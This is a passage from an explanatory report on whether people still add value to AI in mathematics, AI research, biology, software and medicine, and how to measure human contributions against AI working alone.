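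Counting understanding as part of the outcome could also make the comparison meaningless. If the goal is for the mathematicians who worked on a proof to understand it, AI working alone fails by definition, because no mathematicians worked on the proof. A fairer measure would test readers who had no part in the work. Some would read an explanation that AI wrote alone, others would read one that a mathematician and AI wrote together, and both groups would then try to apply the method to a new problem. The pair would no longer win by definition, and AI alone could win if it explained proofs better than any mathematician.

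By the end of November, nobody could have passed such a test on the whole Riemann proof. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with three AI systems, still derives the hypothesis from thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove, and the reader has to rely on the Lean code for those. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and a leading advocate of Lean, said "we don't even know why" the theorem is true.

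## Do people still add to AI in research, laboratory science and software?

A computer can check a finished mathematical proof, but most results in research and engineering can't be checked that way. Someone has to judge which experiments are worth running and whether a small improvement is real or just luck. People who expect humans and AI to keep working together often expect humans to supply that judgment. The best test of that expectation so far comes from AI research.

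### Choosing the next experiment

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of making a new AI model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training runs, and research. Good researchers need what people in the field call "taste", the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the ability to design experiments and interpret results on eight AI research tasks, separately from the ability to write code.

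They did this by splitting the work between two roles. The "Coder" was always the same AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, and it wrote and ran all the code. The "Researcher" was either a human expert or the AI model under test. A round went like this:

1. The Researcher described an experiment in words.
2. A monitoring program checked that the description left no research decisions to the Coder.
3. The Coder carried out the experiment and reported the results.
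4. The Researcher read the report and designed the next experiment.

Nobody told the Coder whether its instructions came from a person or a model. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours in total.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret, but they published a ninth they had decided not to use. The Researcher gets about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, including spam and cookie notices, and has to select 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score depends on how well the model then predicts new text, and every language counts equally. There are only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would mean using the Zulu text four or five times. The Researcher has to work out whether that is better than giving Zulu a smaller share, and which pages to throw away.

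To compare a model with an expert, Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score of whichever did worse and ask how much computing each needed to reach it:

compute multiplier = expert's computing hours / model's computing hours

If the model takes 20 hours to reach the score the expert finishes with after 40, the multiplier is 2. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task and only the best attempt counted, while the models' scores were averages of six attempts.

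Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task from the experts' results too barely changes the multiplier. The lead over people is recent, since Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 in the same test.

### Which arms did TasteVal have?

The experts could use Opus 4.8 to write their code, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the main comparison doesn't include an expert who worked with Opus 5.5. The human arm was therefore a human–AI pair, in which a person gave the directions and an AI carried them out. Many people expect this division of labour to last, but on these tasks an AI that gave the directions itself did better than these pairs.

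An expert might still have improved on Opus 5.5 by adding to its decisions instead of replacing them. The multipliers for individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, so the average could hide tasks on which the experts were well ahead. Suppose a model were 20 times as efficient as the expert on one task and about a quarter as efficient on another. TasteVal averages multipliers by multiplying them and taking a root, which gives

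√(20 × 0.265) ≈ 2.3

A pair that knew whom to follow on which task could then do much better than either partner.

The transcripts also suggest what an expert could add. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, and the strongest human researchers measured this random variation in their first experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another leading Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that models are worse than the experts at judging whether a result means anything. But a properly set-up AI-alone arm could include a one-sentence instruction to measure the variation first and ignore any smaller improvement.

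The experts didn't bring new inventions to these tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare the submitted solutions with the published literature. It found no major component that was new to the literature in any of the 540 AI submissions it labelled, or in any of the human ones. Of the experts' solutions, 72% combined known methods in a new way, 20% only tuned an existing recipe, and 8% changed one of the methods they borrowed. Forty hours of computing may be too little for an invention. The problems were also chosen in advance, so the tasks can't show whether people are better than AI at choosing them.

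All eight tasks gave quick and reliable scores, which real research often doesn't. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore withheld the scoring method on four tasks and tested Opus 5.0 again. Its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. This doesn't show that people can add more when scores are unavailable, because the experts had the scores when they did these tasks and might have done just as badly without them. With so few tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

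A joint arm, in which an expert advises the AI, would have to improve results enough to justify the expert's pay. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, while an attempt by an expert cost $9,123. Ten hours of advice at the experts' rate of $119 an hour would cost $1,190, enough for four more attempts by the AI. The advice would therefore have to help more than making five attempts without it and keeping the best. The money could instead pay for more reasoning by the AI. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while it waited for results, its total cost rose by 53% and it became 1.38 times as efficient, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no gain.

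### Inside the AI companies

Researchers at AI companies work on larger and messier problems than those in TasteVal, and use AI all the time. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. OpenAI concludes that people are still central to AI development.

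These are scores for AI alone. They leave plenty of room for people to help, but to show that people do help, we would also need to know how often a researcher and an agent together complete the tasks the agent fails, and how often the agent would succeed if it tried again.

Udinmwen also reports that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, which makes it much easier for a person to be worth their cost. At the rate Jaffe and Sherburn used, a researcher costs $952 for an eight-hour day, or about 4% of that bill. Spending the $952 on agents instead would buy 4% more computing, so the researcher only has to improve the agents' work by more than that extra computing would. OpenAI's researchers surely cost several times as much, but even $9,520 a day would buy only 41% more computing. In TasteVal, a whole attempt costs $282, so a researcher at $952 a day looks very expensive.

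The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes a comparison, using real research sessions at Anthropic, between the researcher's next step and the one an AI proposed. The AI's step was judged better in 50% of cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and in 60% for Claude Mythos. If we ignore ties, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in favour of Mythos. These odds are much lower than the 50 to 1 that made the doctor's task so hard in the earlier example, and a researcher with a fairly modest sense of when the AI is wrong could improve on its choices. However, the comparison didn't include an arm in which researchers tried to do this.

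*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research but that humans remain involved. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

The 88% describes how DeepMind works now, but it doesn't show that engineers' involvement improves the code, because "steer or contribute" could cover different things. An engineer who tells an agent which feature to build is steering it, but an agent working alone would get the same request. An engineer who notices halfway through that the design will fail under heavy load, and suggests another, has improved the result. DeepMind could find out how much engineers improve the code by giving agents a random sample of past requests to finish alone, then having engineers compare the results with the original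 code without knowing which was which.

The percentage could also understate what people contribute. If agents complete a thousand routine changes alone and an engineer redesigns one crucial part of the system, the human share of changes is tiny, but the redesign may be worth more than all the other changes combined.

The same report finds no significant acceleration of AI research from beginning to end. This is disappointing for augmentation, because if AI made researchers much more productive, we might expect the whole laboratory to progress faster. A bottleneck elsewhere in the process could explain why it didn't. But the finding is not evidence that AI alone would be faster.

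DeepMind has since described agents with more freedom. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that agents there now control part of the computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini development, says that fully self-improving AI is still far away. The company hasn't disclosed how much computing the agents control. If researchers and agents have separate budgets, DeepMind may already be able to compare the results each group gets.

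### A researcher who asked about gaps

A small demonstration, *When does an AI metric agree with humans?*, compared an AI agent working alone with an agent working with a researcher. The agent had to improve a language model by training it on pairs of answers in which people had preferred one answer to the other. Paid volunteers then compared answers from the trained and untrained models to test whether the training had worked.

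The agent's own training recipes produced no improvement distinguishable from chance. A researcher then asked it to look for gaps in what it had tried. The agent proposed training a small add-on instead of the whole model, and keeping only pairs of answers in which one was clearly better. People preferred the resulting models' answers to the untrained model's 66.4% and 59.7% of the time, both clearly better than chance.

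The pair did better than the agent alone, but the researcher seems to deserve little credit for the gain. Both technical ideas came from the agent. The researcher's instruction to "look for gaps" was nearly as general as Jarred Sumner's encouragement to Claude, and a program could have given it too. The pair also had an extra round of work after the agent's first recipes. A fair comparison would give the agent alone the same extra round, with a standard instruction to review what it had missed.

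People made a more specific contribution at the end. An automatic score ranked the second of these two recipes above the first, but the volunteers preferred the first. This was the only difference between the two rankings of the four trained recipes. Someone who relied on the automatic score would have chosen the worse model. The volunteers had information that the agent lacked, because the goal was to write answers that people like. But the agent could also get that information by paying for the same survey.

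### Proteins and untested ideas

In laboratory science, work with AI has to wait for the results of physical experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes an attempt to design new proteins with general-purpose models, which reason and write code but were not built for biology. The most demanding laboratory test was to design small proteins that attach to a given target, as many drugs do.

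For one target, a receptor involved in the immune system, the model first suggested how the two proteins might fit together. It then wrote and ran code to explore which shapes and building blocks would support that fit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the results and says who or what did each part of the work:

- GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes.
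- Specialised biology models supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and selected the candidates for testing.
- OpenAI and the protein company Onava had the candidates tested in a laboratory.

Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target, with at least one success for each of the five targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a success rate of 19%. The figures come from separate experiments, so part of the difference may be due to the choice of targets or how candidates were selected.

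A second round went much better, probably because it began with proteins that already worked. The model rewrote the target-binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still bound. For fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, 179 of 272 new versions (66%) still bound. An unreleased OpenAI model also scored 43.7% on a computer benchmark, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but no laboratory has tested those designs.

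This is a good example of partners with different strengths, but the partners are two kinds of AI. A biologist might have helped by picking better candidates. If an expert could have rejected half of the 287 failures before testing without losing any of the 35 successes, the hit rate would have risen to nearly 20%. A better selection program might do the same. To find out whether a biologist helps, the experimenters would have to test candidates chosen by the program alone alongside candidates chosen by the program and a biologist.

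People still have plenty to do for now because ideas need laboratory tests. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and surveyed 637 British and American scientists. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested ideas, according to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. The scientists also spent a lot of time checking AI's output. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, also reports that AI isn't helping as much in the laboratory.

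Codreanu told Gamble that discovery is still limited by the kinds of task "that AI may not yet be very good at". As long as that is true, AI would have trouble finishing many projects without people. But we can't tell from a growing backlog of ideas whether people choose the right ones. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists who use AI lean towards safer questions, which could make the joint work less original.

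The survey measures what scientists believe AI does for them, so at best it is evidence of augmentation. We can't tell from the hours saved how many more discoveries the scientists made, and no AI system worked through the same projects alone.

Usage records show in more detail what scientists and AI each contribute. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists often asked the AI what to investigate when they were looking for a new direction, but when they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

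After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or change its answer. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when a request needed more expertise. Experts may therefore be correcting AI where their knowledge matters most. Showing that they improved the work would require comparing its quality before and after they stepped in, because a request for clarification adds nothing to the result and some corrections may have been wrong. Liao and colleagues, two of whom work for OpenAI and one of whom is a contractor there, also found that 98% of the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

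### Code and a 270-digit number

Software engineers can often measure the result of their work within minutes, so a comparison should be easier in software than in biology. But the figures that companies publish mostly describe how they work. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, developers at Google review the AI's code. The company also says that agents and developers completed a complex migration of existing code to a new system six times faster than was possible a year earlier.

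Google's faster migration is an impressive gain, but the comparison is with a year earlier, when Google had different AI tools and perhaps a different process. It shows what developers and agents can do together, but not whether the agents needed the developers. A trial that randomly assigned developers to work with or without an AI tool would be better evidence that AI augments developers, but it would also need to test the AI alone to show whether the developers added anything.

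The RSA challenge numbers give computer security a clearer measure of success. Each is the product of two large primes, and the challenge is to find them. Anyone can check an answer with a single multiplication. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on the primes being practically impossible to find when the number is long enough. The public record had stood at 829 bits, or 250 decimal digits, since 2020.

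The factoring record was broken twice in September 2026, PostQuantum.com reported that month in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude*. On 3 September, Eric Lu of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, used Devin to factor an 862-bit number. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit (270-digit) number. In both cases, the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips (GPUs) and ran it on otherwise idle machines.

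Lu and Weis evidently chose these numbers as their target and had access to the machines. An agent working alone would get the same target and machines, so only technical decisions they made along the way would count. For example, it would be joint production if Weis had noticed that one stage of the calculation was wasting most of the computing time and told Claude how to reorganise it, but oversight if he only approved requests for more machines. The record is the same in both cases, so we would need the full exchange between each of them and the agent to tell which happened.

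We also can't tell from the two records which person or which agent contributed more. Weis already knew that the first record was possible, and he may have had more hardware. Nobody entered Claude alone, or a cryptographer with the old software and the same GPUs. The 2005 freestyle chess tournament was a better test in that respect, because computers competed against teams of people and computers.

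### Who leads where

The table shows which arms each piece of evidence includes, and which arm did better where there was a comparison.

| Evidence | Person with AI | AI alone | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment choice (Jaffe and Sherburn) | Expert directs an AI coder | Yes | AI alone |
| Training recipes (*When does an AI metric agree with humans?*) | Researcher prompts the agent | Yes, with less work | The pair |
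| OpenAI's research tasks (Udinmwen) | No | Yes | No comparison |
| DeepMind's code changes (Google) | Yes, in about 88% | Not on the same changes | No comparison |
| Protein designs (OpenAI) | No | Yes, apart from the laboratory tests | No comparison |
| Scientists' survey (Codreanu and colleagues) | Yes, by their own account | No | No comparison |
| RSA records | Yes | No | No comparison |

The result in which AI alone won has stronger support, because that study used seven tasks, expert opponents and equal computing for the experiments. Its tasks had a fixed goal and quick, reliable scores. The pair won in one small project, where success depended on what people liked. That difference might explain the results, but two studies are far too few to tell, and the second would need to be repeated with an equal amount of work for the agent.

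In laboratory science, the surveys show that people still do much of the work, but not that projects led jointly by people and AI discover more than projects led by AI alone. Even the most detailed figures on software describe only what engineers do, not what would happen if they stopped. In AI research, Jaffe and Sherburn's experts had to choose every experiment without the AI that beat them, so we still don't know whether experts working with that AI would do better than the AI alone, which is the most relevant comparison for frontier work.

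## In which kinds of task could a joint advantage persist?

To judge whether a joint advantage might persist as AI improves, we can ask whether a more capable AI would still need what the person supplies. Experiments can't test this directly, because they can't pair people with AI that doesn't exist yet. Ferrario and colleagues also point out that the standard definition of complementarity leaves open the conditions under which we should expect an advantage to persist.

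Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, trace joint advantages to two sources. One partner may have information the other lacks, or may be better at using the information they share. To test the effect of information, they asked 101 online participants to estimate the prices of 15 houses with advice from an AI model. The model knew each house's location, size and number of rooms. About half of the participants also saw a photograph, which the experimenters withheld from the AI. The average errors were:

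| | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Only the people with a photograph did significantly better with the AI's help than the AI did alone, cutting its error by 9%. Without the AI, they did much worse than it did. But current AI models can process images, so a properly set-up AI would now get the photograph too.

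In the second experiment, people and an AI sorted 15 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Some people worked with an ordinary AI and others with one trained to do well on images that people find hard. Alone, each AI got 4 of the 15 wrong (26.7%), and people got about 30% wrong. Pairs with the ordinary AI got 24.7% wrong, and pairs with the specially trained one got 14.6% wrong. The specially trained AI was the better partner even though it did worse alone on the full set of test images, getting 34% wrong against the ordinary AI's 27%.

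Joint advantages based on information seem likelier to last than those based on skill. A more capable AI will tend to close a gap in skill, but it won't close a gap in information unless it can work out the missing facts or somebody gives it access to them.

### An input or a partner

The table lists six things a person might still supply.

| What the person supplies | Example | What would end the need |
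|---|---|---|
| Information the AI can't observe | A nurse's impression of a patient | Sensors that pick up the same signs |
| Different errors | A diagnosis that several AI systems miss | AI systems that err differently from each other, or hardly at all |
| Judgment when results are slow | The choice of a 20-year research programme | Early signs that reliably predict the outcome |
| Preferences and goals | A singer's choice between cancer treatments | Accurate predictions of the person's reactions |
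| Physical, legal or social access | Consent, trust or a signature | Robots, new laws or greater trust in AI |
| Understanding | Engineers who can run a power grid without AI | Agreement that nobody needs to understand it |

A joint advantage may not persist if the AI can get what it needs from a person and then carry on alone. It could ask for the information once, build a model of the preference, or be given the access. We therefore need to distinguish a human *input* from a human *partner*. An input is something the AI can collect at a known point, such as a measurement or the answer to a question. A partner has to follow the work, because nobody can tell beforehand what the AI will need or because the contribution depends on what has happened so far. As a rough test, a person who could have written everything down before the work began is supplying an input.

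Either one can produce a joint advantage if it improves the result. But someone who answers one question and contributes nothing more is a poor example of people and AI making discoveries together.

Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, have partners in mind. Their framework, which appeared in the journal PNAS Nexus, divides a team's thinking into three functions and assigns part of each to people:

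- In reasoning, people set the goals and sign off on important decisions, while AI checks for inconsistencies and keeps records.
- In memory, AI stores and retrieves information, while people check it and add know-how that nobody has written down.
- In attention, AI watches everything all the time, while people deal with ambiguous or unfamiliar cases.

People also design the team by deciding who does what and when to involve someone else. Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration* quotes Anita Woolley, who worked on the framework, as saying "people provide context, judgment, and accountability".

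This division of work is sensible now, but much of it depends on AI's current weaknesses. If AI learned to handle unfamiliar cases better than people do, there would be no reason to leave those cases to people. People would still be needed for accountability if Gonzalez and colleagues are right that an AI system can't bear responsibility however well it performs.

### At the bedside

Nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs show it. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) had nurses rate their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of every shift, and found that the ratings predicted deterioration within 24 hours. The researchers warn that models based on medical records may miss what nurses know.

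Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, looked for the same knowledge without asking nurses. They counted how often nurses recorded observations, because a worried nurse tends to check on a patient more often. They used intensive-care records from American hospitals to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. Of the patients flagged by a standard score based on vital signs, 12% died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 26% of those flagged by a model that also used the nurses' recording habits. This model also identified slightly more of the patients who deteriorated (28% against 24%).

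Some of that improvement may have nothing to do with nurses, because the researchers trained the combined model on the data but used a fixed cut-off for the standard score. Wan and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which patients in hospital units with a warning system based partly on such habits had a 35.6% lower risk of death. The system came with a new display and staff training, so the trial can't show how much the nurses' information helped.

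The AI couldn't ask for the nurse's impression just once, because the patient's condition keeps changing. Nurses may also find it hard to put a vague concern into words. But the AI could collect a worry score every shift, or read the recording times by itself. Somebody therefore has to keep watching the patient, but they don't have to work in partnership with the AI.

A model by Amin and colleagues helps to explain why a better AI might still need such an input. They divide the evidence into pieces the AI can access and pieces it can't. A more capable AI uses more of the accessible pieces but gets nothing from the others. They illustrate the value of separate evidence with a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. Suppose a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them has examined the patient and flags the disease, the patient has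 a 6.5% chance of having it. If both flag it from separate evidence, the chance is 83%, which might justify a treatment that neither could justify alone.

However, the doctor's evidence could lose most of its value if the AI improved, even if the AI still had no access to that evidence. If the AI wrongly flagged only one healthy patient in 10,000 and still detected 70% of cases, a patient it flagged would have an 88% chance of having the disease.

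New sensors could also make the information accessible to AI. *Deep Learning for Identification of Acute Illness and Facial Cues of Illness* is about reading the facial signs of sickness that contribute to a clinician's first impression. *Promoting User Involvement to Foster Technological Citizenship in the Digitizing Healthcare Domain* describes a project in the Netherlands that is testing an AI camera to continuously monitor patients recovering from heart surgery. Such a camera could capture some of what nurses now see, but not what they learn by touch or smell.

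When a written case includes all the relevant facts, a clinician has no private information to add. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked on written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

### Mistakes that AI systems share

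People can still help with written cases if they make different mistakes from the AI. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used a formula to combine lists of likely diagnoses from doctors and five language models. Across 2,133 cases, mixed groups did better than groups of only doctors or only models. Adding doctors' answers improved even the combined result of all five models, which outperformed 85% of the doctors. When a model's list left out the right diagnosis, an individual doctor named it 30% to 38% of the time.

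These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and each missed the diagnosis in at least a third of cases. Newer models probably miss fewer, which would make their mistakes harder to find, as in the earlier calculation about overruling a 99.5% accurate AI.

Better AI systems could nevertheless go on sharing mistakes, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. Adding another model then helps very little. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) makes this general point about combining several models' marks. We can calculate the limit for a simple average. If n judges are equally accurate and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r, their average is as good as that of

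n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and even a million are worth only 1.3. At a correlation of 0.2, a large crowd is worth almost five.

Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters, but that figure comes from other research. Chance events can make any forecasters' errors look alike, so to compare people with models we would need both groups' correlations on the same questions. The models may also have learned some of their mistakes from people, and people can't correct mistakes that they make too. The biases of human forecasters before ChatGPT came out closely resembled the models' biases across five subject areas (a correlation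 of 0.87, though from only five points).

Mathematicians may be more varied than forecasters. In an interview with Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that the few leading models differed slightly in approach but were much less diverse than people. He said the models tended to solve the same problems, whereas some mathematicians he knew and considered much better than himself probably couldn't prove his theorems as quickly as he could. He spoke before the proofs of late 2026, so the models' range may have grown since.

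Even if people remain useful because their errors differ from AI's, they may not be working with it as partners. In the medical study, the doctors never talked to the models, and a formula combined their answers. Developers could also train AI systems to differ from each other, much as Hemmer and colleagues trained one to differ from people.

### When the results take years

People's judgment could stay useful for longer in decisions whose results take many years to appear, such as a health agency's choice between two 20-year vaccine research programmes. An AI system can't practise such a decision the way a chess program can practise chess, and skill at tasks with quick results may not carry over to it.

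But people don't get quick results either. An official might see one or two such programmes through in a career, and could easily learn the wrong lesson from them. Gonzalez and colleagues write that people keep an advantage in open-ended, strategic tasks with a lot of unwritten context, but they cite no experiment that measured it. They also expect the largest joint gains in complex, uncertain work such as diagnosis, where people and AI make different errors. But in the 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, pairs did worse on average in decision tasks than the better of the person or the AI alone, so uncertainty is not enough by itself to produce a joint gain.

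If people have better judgment about slow results, the agency would probably need a partner. Experienced officials could write down their advice at the start, but they couldn't foresee every failed trial, new virus or rival discovery over the next 20 years, so someone would have to reconsider the plan as these arose.

A reliable early sign of success could end the joint advantage. For example, if antibody levels after one year predicted a vaccine's long-term protection, an AI system could learn from many short trials instead of waiting for one long programme.

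### True by definition?

When a task depends on people's preferences, access or understanding, we can easily define success so that AI alone can't achieve it. The claim that people and AI do better together is then true by definition, and we learn little about capability from it.

Suppose a singer with throat cancer can choose between an operation that gives her a better chance of survival and radiotherapy that is more likely to save her voice. The AI can't work out from medical knowledge how much she values her voice. It can ask her once at the start, but the AI working alone would get her answer as an input too.

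A patient becomes a partner if her wishes develop during treatment in ways the AI can't predict. For example, she may mind less about losing her voice after trying a computer-generated copy of it.

If we count a treatment as successful only when the patient chose it, an AI that chooses for her fails by definition. That may be the right rule for a hospital, since she has a right to decide. To learn whether patients' involvement also improves the result, we could ask them a year after treatment how satisfied they are. Patients whose AI heard their wishes only at the start might be as satisfied as those whose AI consulted them throughout, or less so.

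Access raises a similar problem. Gonzalez and colleagues give the example of a bank where AI assesses the risk of each loan, while human officers decide borderline cases and explain the decisions. If the law requires an officer's signature, like an engineer's on the plans for a bridge, a more intelligent AI won't remove the need for it, but a change in the law could do so immediately.

For the comparison, one could assume that the AI working alone already has such permission. The officer would then contribute to a joint advantage only by improving the loans, for example by learning something from an applicant that led to a better decision. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* similarly sets aside ethical and legal reasons for involving a person, and asks why people should be involved at all when they would make better decisions by simply following a more accurate AI.

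Sometimes a person improves the result directly by having access that a machine lacks. People who distrust machines might give blood samples to a local nurse but refuse a robot, and without the samples there would be no study. Any trusted person could collect them, though, and the nurse would no longer be needed for this if people came to trust the robot as much. Whether the nurse is a partner depends on whether the study needs one visit or a relationship that lasts for years.

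Understanding can't be handed over in the same way. If a city wants its engineers to be able to run the power grid when the AI fails, they have to learn how it works themselves. They have to take part throughout, because a good teacher responds to what the learner finds confusing. But improving their own knowledge is different from helping the AI design a better grid.

A fair comparison would vary only whether AI explains alone or with an expert, as with the "digestion" of mathematical proofs. AI can't do the engineers' learning for them, but it may be able to teach them without a human colleague.

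Understanding also counts as a capability if people later use it to get better results. For example, engineers who understand the grid might prevent a blackout that the AI would have caused. We can test for this advantage without treating understanding as an end in itself, though the advantage would shrink as the AI failed less often.

### Closed problems with a fast checker

A lasting joint advantage is least plausible when the problem is fixed, the AI has all the relevant information, and a computer can check each answer quickly, which gives the AI reliable feedback. Factoring a large number and proving a given statement in Lean are examples. Neither requires anyone to observe a patient or find out what a person prefers.

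Automatic checking also makes the AI's mistakes much less costly. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is more than 99% for 500 attempts. The checker throws out the failures and keeps the solution. Without a checker, the same 500 attempts would contain about five correct answers, and somebody would still have to recognise one of them.

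A person who suggested a better approach and doubled the chance of success to 2% would save about 250 attempts. That advice could be worth a lot if each attempt cost $1,000, but not if it cost 10 cents, so its value falls as computing gets cheaper.

The guided proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an awkward case for this argument, because it solved a closed problem with automatic checking. If Claude would never have tried the right approach alone, more attempts wouldn't have helped. A person's guidance could then be necessary even on a closed problem, until a later model or a different AI system would try that approach without it.

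## How can joint work be told apart from oversight of automation?

A record of who took part in a piece of work is weak evidence of who improved it, because someone may approve 500 of an AI's requests in a week without changing anything. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to run commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of these requests are probably routine, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

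But a single remark can decide the result. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) describe an AI agent that spent 44 steps trying to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. When they replaced that email with a better one and let the agent continue, it succeeded in 5 of 5 runs, compared with 1 of 5 when it sent its own email again. Another proposed correction, which changed a refund one step earlier, cut the success rate from 3 in 5 to zero. Other AI models proposed these corrections, but a person's remark could matter just as much.

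Asking people what they contributed doesn't settle the question either. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) traced who had shaped the goals in 638 records of people working with AI. The models accounted for 11% to 26% of the shaping of goals, but considerably more of the detailed requirements. People in a user study shifted their view of who had contributed what by nearly 2 points on a five-point scale when they saw this kind of analysis.

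Joint production can turn into oversight by accident. Shi and colleagues built a system in which an AI divided a question into parts and left a person to answer the parts it was unsure of. On one set of factual questions, the AI filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of the sessions it left the person nothing to answer. People mostly reviewed the AI's work, although the designers had wanted them to supply what was missing.

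To find out what a person adds, we have to change what they are allowed to do and see what happens to the results.

### A hundred hard problems

Suppose we try several arrangements on the same 100 hard problems, with the same budget for each. The numbers are invented.

| Who works on the problems | Solved |
|---|---|
| People alone | 10 |
| AI alone | 40 |
| AI, with a person who can only approve or reject | 42 |
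| AI, with a second AI in the person's place | 47 |
| AI, with a person who contributes freely | 55 |

The joint advantage is 55 − 40 = 15 problems. Approval alone reproduces 2 of the 15, and a second AI reproduces 7. What remains specific to the human contribution is

55 − max(40, 42, 47) = 8

We subtract only the best alternative because the 2 problems gained through approval may be among the 7 gained through the second AI. If they are, subtracting both gains would count those 2 problems twice.

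The 8 is also a net figure. The person might have helped solve 12 problems that the second AI missed, and failed on 4 that it got right. Someone who could combine the two perfectly would then solve 59. (Whether a difference of 8 in 100 could be luck is a matter for the next section.)

### Only approve or reject

In the approval-only test, the person sees everything they would normally see but can only say yes or no. After a no, the AI tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

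A person who just approves or rejects answers can only choose among those the AI produces. Suppose the AI makes up to five attempts at each of 100 problems, and at least one attempt is right on 48 of them. A perfect approver would score 48, the highest score possible by approving and rejecting. Ferrario points out this limit for any choice between existing answers. If the AI and a person who contributes to the answers solve 55 of the same problems, at least 7 of their correct answers were not among the AI's own attempts.

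Real approvers may fall well short of the limit. Shi and colleagues showed people three candidate answers from an AI. When the AI's favourite was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test about deception and 16% on a test about values.

If approval alone reproduces the whole joint advantage, the person's role was oversight, however much they talked to the AI. If it reproduces only 2 problems out of 15, something else produced the rest, but it may not have been something only a person could do.

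### A second AI in the person's place

The replacement test gives a second AI the same problem, drafts and opportunities to comment as the person had. The second AI should also get a note of whatever the person knew privately, as far as anyone can write it down. If it does equally well, the person was supplying information rather than working as a partner.

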